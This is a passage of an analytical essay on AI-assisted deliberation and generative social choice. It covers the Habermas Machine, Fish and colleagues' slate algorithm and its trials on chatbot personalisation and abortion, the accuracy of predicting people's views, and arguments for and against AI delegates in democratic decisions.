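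Ranked voting gives the minority some further protection, because each table chooses among many statements instead of between two sides. At a table split 6 to 4, a compromise wins if two of the six and all of the four prefer it to the majority's statement. But if all six put the same uncompromising statement first, it beats every alternative by at least 6 to 4, and the Schulze method must choose it. So ranking protects the four only if the model has written a compromise that some of the six prefer to their own side's statement.

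It is also unclear who would vote at the higher levels. If the second model predicted a ranking from each table's statement, the four people who lost at their table would have no vote in the cluster. Tessler and colleagues say that participants should be able to approve or reject what the AI proposes. A direct vote of all 1,000 on the final statement would allow the 784 to reject it.

A final vote does not bring back concerns that were dropped at earlier stages. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 residents worry about something that nobody else mentions, such as wheelchair access. With random seating, about 18 tables would have at least one of them. If the mediator has a 50 per cent chance of including a point that appears in at least one of its ten inputs, the concern has a nearly even chance of reaching the final statement. If the mediator's inclusion rate is only 10 per cent, the concern's chance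 is under 2 per cent. Experiments with groups of five don't show which inclusion rate is closer to the truth.

### Checking a statement for 1,000 people

The most agreeable statement may also be empty. "Young people's views matter, and any change to the voting age needs careful thought" might satisfy Ana, Ben and Carla without telling a government what to do. Tessler and colleagues recognise that, although the statements in their small groups were informative, rewarding a system for endorsement could produce short, bland ones in large and diverse groups. Some rules in Anthropic's public constitution had the same weakness.

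A detailed statement would be more useful but harder to check. It could contain an opinion that no one expressed, leave out one that many people did, or give a view too much weight. The researchers say that a human could not combine 1,000 opinions, which seems too strong, since a council could pay someone to read all 65,000 words in a little over four hours at an ordinary pace. But few participants would spend four hours checking a process that had taken 15 minutes of their time. Even a careful reader would find it hard to say whether a 126-word statement gives the right weight to the views in a text 500 times as long.

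AI could help with the checking. Tessler and colleagues cite an experiment in which critiques written by a language model helped people find more flaws in summaries. Relying on AI alone calls for some caution, however. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* compared people's ratings of summaries with those of general-purpose language models and found correlations below 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A smaller model trained on human ratings reached about 0.48, which is still moderate.

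The same study used that smaller model to score summaries of different numbers of opinions. The scores rose up to about 100 opinions and then levelled off. The researchers take this as a sign that language models make poor use of larger inputs. A more generous reading is that a summary of 300 opinions represented the average participant about as well as a summary of 100.

Minorities were represented less well than the average suggests. On a question about tariffs with 1,000 opinions, people who thought most Americans disagreed with them scored up to 0.08 lower for representation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions that software identified as unusual also scored lower, while random groups of the same size showed almost no gap. These two minorities hardly overlapped, so a check designed to protect one could miss the other. The study tested ordinary summaries. The Habermas Machine's simulated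 election and critiques might represent minorities better, but its results with groups of five are not enough to show that.

Splitting the crowd into tables makes the statements much easier to check, which may be the best argument for doing it. A participant could compare her table's statement with ten opinions, her cluster's with ten table statements, and the final statement with ten cluster statements. She would read about 3,200 words, which would take about 13 minutes. She would check only her own branch, so the town would depend on someone at every other table doing the same.

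Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a more direct aid. Software would link each clause of a statement to the opinions behind it, and test each link by deleting the opinion and checking whether the clause changed. Each statement would have to name an unresolved conflict of values, which should make bland statements harder to produce. Each participant could challenge at least three clauses a round, so a group of 1,000 could raise 3,000 challenges, and organisers would need a way to handle them. The design has not yet been trialled.

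### Whether a private exchange with a mediator is deliberation

Participants in the Habermas Machine never communicate directly with one another. Each writes to the AI mediator and reads what it writes back. This is called caucus mediation, after the practice of human mediators who meet each party separately. A thousand people could take part without reading any opinion in another participant's own words.

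Participants still exchange some reasons. Ana can read Ben's argument in the group statement and answer it in her critique, which is more than Polis offers. But she can't ask Ben what he meant, and if the mediator leaves his argument out, she never has to answer it.

Critics have also questioned whether agreement should be the goal. Zaghouani summarises an objection by the scholar Volpe that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around consensus. On this view, a system that selects statements for endorsement may cut short the argument that would make agreement worthwhile. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the 2024 findings but holds that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation.

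Tessler and colleagues have a reasonable defence. People may be franker with a mediator than in front of strangers who might judge them, and no one can dominate the discussion by talking. In surveys after the experiments, participants mostly felt that they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwelcome pressure to adopt a view. A statement of common ground can also record both where a group agrees and where it disagrees, and so prepare for a later debate or vote.

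They concede that people may lose trust and empathy by not meeting, but they weigh this against the interests of everyone who has to live with the decisions of a small face-to-face meeting without having a seat in it. This is their strongest point, though it depends on those people taking part once there is room for them.

The defence is weaker on Fishkin's requirement of good information. The original design deliberately set this question aside, giving participants no briefing materials or experts, and even the virtual assembly left out the fact-finding stage that citizens' assemblies normally have. The system does not check facts, so a group that shares a false belief can receive a well-written statement of it. Tessler and colleagues accept this and say that any real use should be part of a larger process. Adding balanced materials and experts would bring the design closer to a Deliberative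 Poll, but would take more of each participant's time.

In the 2026 paper they suggest that an AI could instead help each person before the group stage, by explaining the issue or by asking questions that help them work out what they think. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), an experiment approved by Google DeepMind's ethics committee, is close to the second idea. Participants either reflect with an AI, reflect without one, or watch an unrelated video. If they ask the AI for a fact, it is instructed to tell them to look it up themselves. Participants then discuss a policy by text in groups of three that include at least one supporter and one opponent. The policies include police use of live facial recognition and work requirements for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. Unlike users of the Habermas Machine, these participants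 can answer one another directly.

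## AI models that predict what people would say: generative social choice

Generative social choice is the most ambitious of the AI-assisted hybrids. Polis, Stanford's video groups and the Habermas Machine all need people to respond to each new statement or question. With generative social choice, people fill in one survey, and a language model then predicts how each of them would rate statements they haven't seen, including ones written after the survey. If the predictions were good enough, organisers could test thousands of statements on a million people without taking up any more of their time.

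Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, normally assumes a fixed list of options. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish et al., 2023) extends it to every statement that anyone could write. The aim is a short slate of statements that each represent an equal share of the public and may contradict one another. Group-aware consensus, the score Anthropic used, instead drops any statement that one opinion group dislikes.

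### How the method picks a slate

The method uses two kinds of language model query. The discriminative query takes one person's survey answers and a statement, and predicts how that person would rate the statement. The generative query takes a set of people and a number *r*, and is meant to produce the statement whose *r*-th highest rating among them is as high as possible. With *r* = 20, the goal is a statement that 20 of them would all rate as highly as possible, however the others rate it.

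For 100 people and a slate of five, each statement should represent 20 people.

1. The generative query finds the statement with the highest 20th-highest rating and adds it to the slate.
2. The discriminative query identifies the 20 people who would rate that statement highest, and the software sets them aside.
3. The software repeats both steps with the remaining 80 people, then 60, and so on until it has five statements.

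No model can search every possible statement, so Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 write a pool of candidates and chose the one with the best predicted ratings. Statements written to suit a large set of people tended to be "milquetoast", while those written for a few like-minded participants did better. Four of the five statements in the first trial were written for these small groups.

### The guarantee for a group of 20

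Fish and colleagues prove that, if the model answers both queries perfectly, the slate will have a property they call balanced justified representation. Let *uᵢ*(*α*) be person *i*'s rating of statement *α*, and let *ω*(*i*) be the statement on the slate that represents her. A slate of *k* statements for *n* people has the property if organisers can assign people to statements in equal numbers (give or take rounding) so that no group *S*, statement *α* and rating *θ* meet all three of these conditions:

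- |*S*| ≥ *n* / *k*
- *uᵢ*(*α*) ≥ *θ* for everyone in *S*
- *uᵢ*(*ω*(*i*)) < *θ* for everyone in *S*

In other words, if a group is large enough to deserve a statement and all its members rate the same statement at *θ* or higher, at least one member must be assigned a statement that she rates at *θ* or higher.

Suppose that 60 of 100 people want a chatbot to ask before it remembers anything about them, 20 want it to remember everything, and 20 want it to remember nothing. Everyone rates their own view 4 and the other two views 1. A slate of the five most popular statements could be five versions of "ask first". With five statements for 100 people, a group of 20 is just large enough to deserve one. The 20 people who want no memory would all rate "remember nothing" 4, but each gets a statement they rate 1, so the slate fails. The algorithm would give three statements to the 60 and one to each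 group of 20.

The proof starts with any 20 people who would all rate some statement at 3 or more. All 20 are still present at the start of the first round in which the software sets any of them aside, so a statement with 20 ratings of at least 3 is available. The generative query must therefore find a statement at least as good, and everyone set aside in that round, including at least one of the 20, rates it at 3 or more.

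The guarantee covers only that one member. The other 19 could all have statements they dislike, because 19 people are too few to meet the first condition. Larger groups do better, since at most 19 of their members can be left out this way.

| People who agree on a statement | Members certain to have one they rate as highly as *θ* | Places on the slate they must fill |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 0 |
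| 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 21 | 2 |
| 60 | 41 | 3 |

This is a precise form of political equality, in which each person controls a hundredth of the slate. It also shows how a short slate disadvantages small groups. With ten statements instead of five, a group would need only 10 members to earn a place.

Real models make mistakes, and *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) works out how these weaken the guarantee. A group may have to be *d* times as large, and its members' ratings of their assigned statements may fall short of *θ* by up to *b* points. If *d* is 1.5 and *b* is 1, a group of 20 has no guarantee. A group of 30 who would all rate a statement at 4 can be sure only that one of them has a statement she rates at 3 or more. The algorithm runs without a measure of the model's errors, so organisers can't tell how much the guarantee has weakened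 unless they also collect real ratings.

Boehmer and colleagues also replace the fixed number of statements with a word limit. If nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite, a slate with a paragraph on each would mislead readers about how common the views are. Under their rule, the majority view gets nine tenths of the words.

### Scaling up the computation

A model can process only a limited number of people's answers at once. With 100 people and five statements, no procedure can guarantee representation if each generative query covers at most 16 people. Fish and colleagues show that this limit matters much less if opinions have some structure, for example if people at opposite extremes rarely agree on something that everyone in the middle rejects. Each generative query then needs only a random sample of participants, whose size does not grow with the population.

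The predictions were also fairly cheap, at about six cents each in 2023. One prediction for each of a million people would have cost about $60,000, and prices have fallen considerably since then.

But the discriminative query needs survey answers from every person it represents. A slate that represents a million people individually therefore requires a million completed surveys, and people have the usual reasons not to fill one in. Organisers could survey a sample instead, as Fish and colleagues did, but then most people would not take part, as with any sample. Their first trial used the answers of 100 people, or about one in 2.6 million American adults.

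### The trial on chatbot personalisation

In that trial, run in November 2023 with a grant from OpenAI, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents on how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online survey platform, and matched them to the population on age, gender and race. Participants read background information and considered three scenarios, then answered four open questions and rated six example statements by how well each captured their full opinion, from "not at all" (0) to "perfectly" (4).

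The resulting slate had five rules:

1. Give users control over how much a chatbot personalises and what data it receives.
2. Let users choose whether it can remember their data.
3. Prioritise privacy and data security.
4. Avoid false or misleading information.
5. Emphasise privacy and require consent for data collection.

A new sample of 100 people then rated these statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the total rating. Seventy-five of the 100 said their assigned statement captured their view "perfectly", and another 18 said "mostly".

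Four of the five rules are about privacy or user control. That share is roughly proportional, since 72 of the original 100 participants raised one of those subjects unprompted in their written answers.

The figure of 93 out of 100 is less impressive than it sounds, because each person counted as represented by the statement that suited her best, and few people object to privacy. One of the six example statements, which GPT-4 wrote before seeing anyone's answers, was that chatbots should always let users opt out of personalisation. Of the first 100 participants, 49 said it captured their view "perfectly", and only three said "poorly" or "not at all". The two samples saw different materials, so their ratings aren't strictly comparable. Still, any sensible statement about user control would probably have achieved a good part of the slate's success.

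Some of the other seven people did not trust companies to respect users' privacy choices, while others thought the benefits of using all available data outweighed the risks. Seven people in 100 are too few to be guaranteed a statement, so the slate could leave them out.

### A harder test on abortion

In a later version of the study, Fish and colleagues chose abortion, a subject on which Americans disagree much more. They again surveyed 100 people, this time matched to the population on gender and 2020 vote. Three of the five statements said that abortion should be legal and a woman's own choice. One said it should be illegal in most cases, and one, a middle position, said it should be permitted after rape or incest or when the mother's life is in danger.

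This fits the participants' opinions well. The researchers matched each person to the one they had rated highest of five example statements. About 60 people favoured one of two statements supporting legal abortion, 17 wanted abortion restricted to certain circumstances, and 15 wanted it to be illegal. The remaining eight, who wanted it allowed in the first trimester and restricted afterwards, were too few to qualify for a statement and did not get one.

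A baseline slate from GPT-4o covered five positions, including a time limit, but gave only two places to the view that about 60 people held. The baseline is a better guide to the range of opinion, and the algorithm's slate to how many people hold each view.

In a new sample, 84 of 100 people said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven ratings. This is stronger evidence than the first trial provided, because no bland statement about abortion would satisfy both sides.

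### How accurate the predictions are

Fish and colleagues tested the discriminative query in the chatbot trial by hiding one of a participant's six ratings and having the model predict it from the rest of their answers. In 600 tests, the predictions were typically within one step of the true rating and avoided the extremes. Avoiding the extremes does little harm, because the algorithm uses only the order of participants' ratings for each statement. But being within one step is a weak standard on a five-step scale, since a model that always guessed "mostly" would meet it for every rating from "somewhat" to "perfectly".

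These results pool all 100 participants, so they don't show whether predictions were worse for some groups. The researchers used a version of GPT-4 without the training that turns a model into an assistant, partly because earlier research had found that such training biases models further towards the opinions of certain demographic groups. The follow-up by Boehmer and colleagues used GPT-4o, which has had that training.

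In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) report a more recent figure for software that predicts how 90 Americans would respond to proposed policies. An AI interviewed each of them about the minimum wage and about whether companies should hire domestic applicants first. GPT-4.1 then predicted their positions on one specific proposal for each topic, matching their votes in an earlier survey 82 per cent of the time. At that rate, it would get about 16 of the 90 people wrong on a typical question.

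That test was also fairly easy, because the interviews covered the same two topics as the votes. It provides little evidence of how well a model would predict people's views on subjects they had never discussed. The 82 per cent accuracy is hard to interpret unless we know how divided the interviewees were. If 80 per cent of them opposed a proposal, a model could score 80 per cent by predicting that everyone opposed it.

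An average can also hide poor results for a minority. Suppose the model predicts the views of one group, a tenth of the population, correctly only 60 per cent of the time. If it is right about 84 per cent of the time for everyone else, its overall accuracy is still about 82 per cent. This is a realistic worry, because experiments on AI summaries have found that the summaries represent minority opinions less well. An organiser would need accuracy figures for each group to rule it out.

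A language model may have written some of the survey answers, and a prediction based on those answers would predict that model's output rather than a person's views. In the abortion study, Fish and colleagues excluded nine of 220 submissions because a language model seemed to have written them. One included the phrase "You've hit the Free plan limit for GPT-4o".

### Delegates for people who are absent

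*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes two proposals for using such predictions in decision-making. Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues trained models on survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to predict individuals' political preferences, aiming to have the models stand in for those people in collective decisions. Jarrett and colleagues propose language agents that would act as people's "digital representatives". Either approach could, in principle, give every citizen a delegate that votes on every question.

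Whether such a vote gives the right result depends on the kind of errors the delegates make. Suppose 60 of 100 people support a proposal and the model is wrong about 18 of the 100. If it is equally likely to be wrong about supporters and opponents, the vote will be about 56 to 44 and the proposal will still pass. If all 18 are supporters wrongly predicted to be opponents, the vote will be 42 to 58 and the proposal will fail.

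Adding more delegates would not correct that kind of bias. A million delegates would have almost no sampling error, but their results could still be 18 points off. A random sample of a thousand real people, with a margin of error of about three points, could easily be a better guide to public opinion. People also miss the value of taking part when a model predicts their votes.

A delegate would also have no considered judgment to report if the person it represents had not deliberated. In Japan's pension poll, delegates that perfectly reproduced participants' first answers would have approved a plan that most of its supporters abandoned after discussing it. A developer could try to predict what people would think after deliberating, perhaps by having their delegates argue with one another. But the only good way to check this prediction is to have a sample of the same people deliberate. Organisers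 would then have less need for a simulated answer, because they would have one from a real mini-public.

The Habermas Machine uses predicted rankings more cautiously, because participants vote on its statements after the simulated election. Tessler and colleagues found that the simulated election contributed most to how much groups liked the statements.

### Practising on AI personas

Agora uses predictions to train people rather than replace them. A user writes a policy and sees 90 avatars, one for each interviewee, lined up by predicted support. She can click on an avatar to hear about a minute of recorded audio in which that person explains the experiences behind their view. She then revises the policy and sees how the predicted support changes.

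Ravi and colleagues tried this with 44 university students (average age 19). They randomly assigned some to the full version and others to one that showed the spread of support but not the people or their reasons. Students with the full version reported understanding other perspectives better, and the policies they wrote more often acknowledged multiple viewpoints. The first result is partly to be expected, since the other students weren't shown anyone's reasons. The second is more persuasive because it is based on what the students wrote rather than their own reports of how well they understood, though the sample was small.

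A prediction error does less damage here, because nobody's rights depend on an avatar's position. Users may learn to please the model, especially since the students who won the most predicted support received a $50 bonus. Ravi and colleagues present Agora as preparation for deliberation or a complement to it, and say that a brief session with the software is not equivalent to deliberating with other people. If it works outside a university, it could improve Deliberation Day or a citizens' assembly, but it would not make up for the people who don't attend.

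### Lazar and Manuali's case against AI in formal decisions

Lazar and Manuali think reliable AI representatives are infeasible at present, but their main argument would apply even if the predictions were good. They want to keep language models "well clear of formal democratic decision-making processes", though they see a useful role for the models in the wider public debate, where citizens look for information and hold leaders to account.

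One of their reasons is that someone who loses a majority vote can see how the count produced the result, which gives her some reason to accept it. If a language model writes the winning statement, she can't inspect why it chose those words, and running it again might produce a different statement. She also can't be sure that nobody manipulated it. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that they have not protected their process against participants who hide instructions to the model in their survey answers.

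The rounds of selection in generative social choice are a published procedure with a proof, so Lazar and Manuali go too far when they say that it applies no explicit rule for combining opinions. But predictions decide whom the software sets aside in each round, and people who lose out can't check those predictions, so a narrower version of the objection holds. Lazar and Manuali also say that 16 per cent of people saw a significant divergence between the generated statements and the views behind them. That figure counts the 16 people in the abortion study who chose neither of the top two ratings, some of whom may have chosen the third-highest, "very well".

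Another reason is that democracy is meant to change the people who take part. People don't develop civic virtue by handing politics over to software, and they can't be influenced by opponents they never meet. This argument is close to Fishkin's case for deliberation, and better predictions would not address it.

They also doubt that delegates would preserve the wisdom of crowds, and ask whether Condorcet's jury theorem would still apply. Under the theorem, a majority vote among many people is almost certain to be right if each voter is more likely than not to be right and voters make their mistakes independently. With 1,001 independent voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. If all 1,001 delegates run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 55 per cent of the time. The accuracy of real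 delegates would fall between these two figures, since each would work from a different person's answers.

Existing institutions also represent people imperfectly. Lazar and Manuali concede that politicians often represent people badly, that a well-made AI agent could follow a person's preferences more faithfully, and that the experiment is "worth running". A voter has to choose between a few candidates, each with positions on dozens of issues, and may agree with the one she picks on only half of them. A random sample leaves out nearly everyone. So the mistakes AI delegates would make are not enough to rule them out.

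But an AI delegate's mistakes differ from those of a random sample or an elected politician. Chance errors in a random sample are as likely to favour one side as the other, and organisers can calculate their probable size in advance. A model that misclassifies the views of people who write in a dialect may do so in every consultation. Voters can remove a politician who represents them badly, whereas a citizen may never find out how her delegate voted. Organisers could show her each vote and let her overrule it. This would be a real improvement, but she would then need to spend time on every question, which the delegate was meant to spare her.

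These objections are much weaker against a slate that only describes public opinion. A mini-public could start from such a slate and reject any statement it found misleading. Fish and colleagues suggest going further by having both participants and models propose statements and letting people vote on which to include. They accept that this would make the process harder to scale, and describe their method as offering new compromises between legitimacy and scale.
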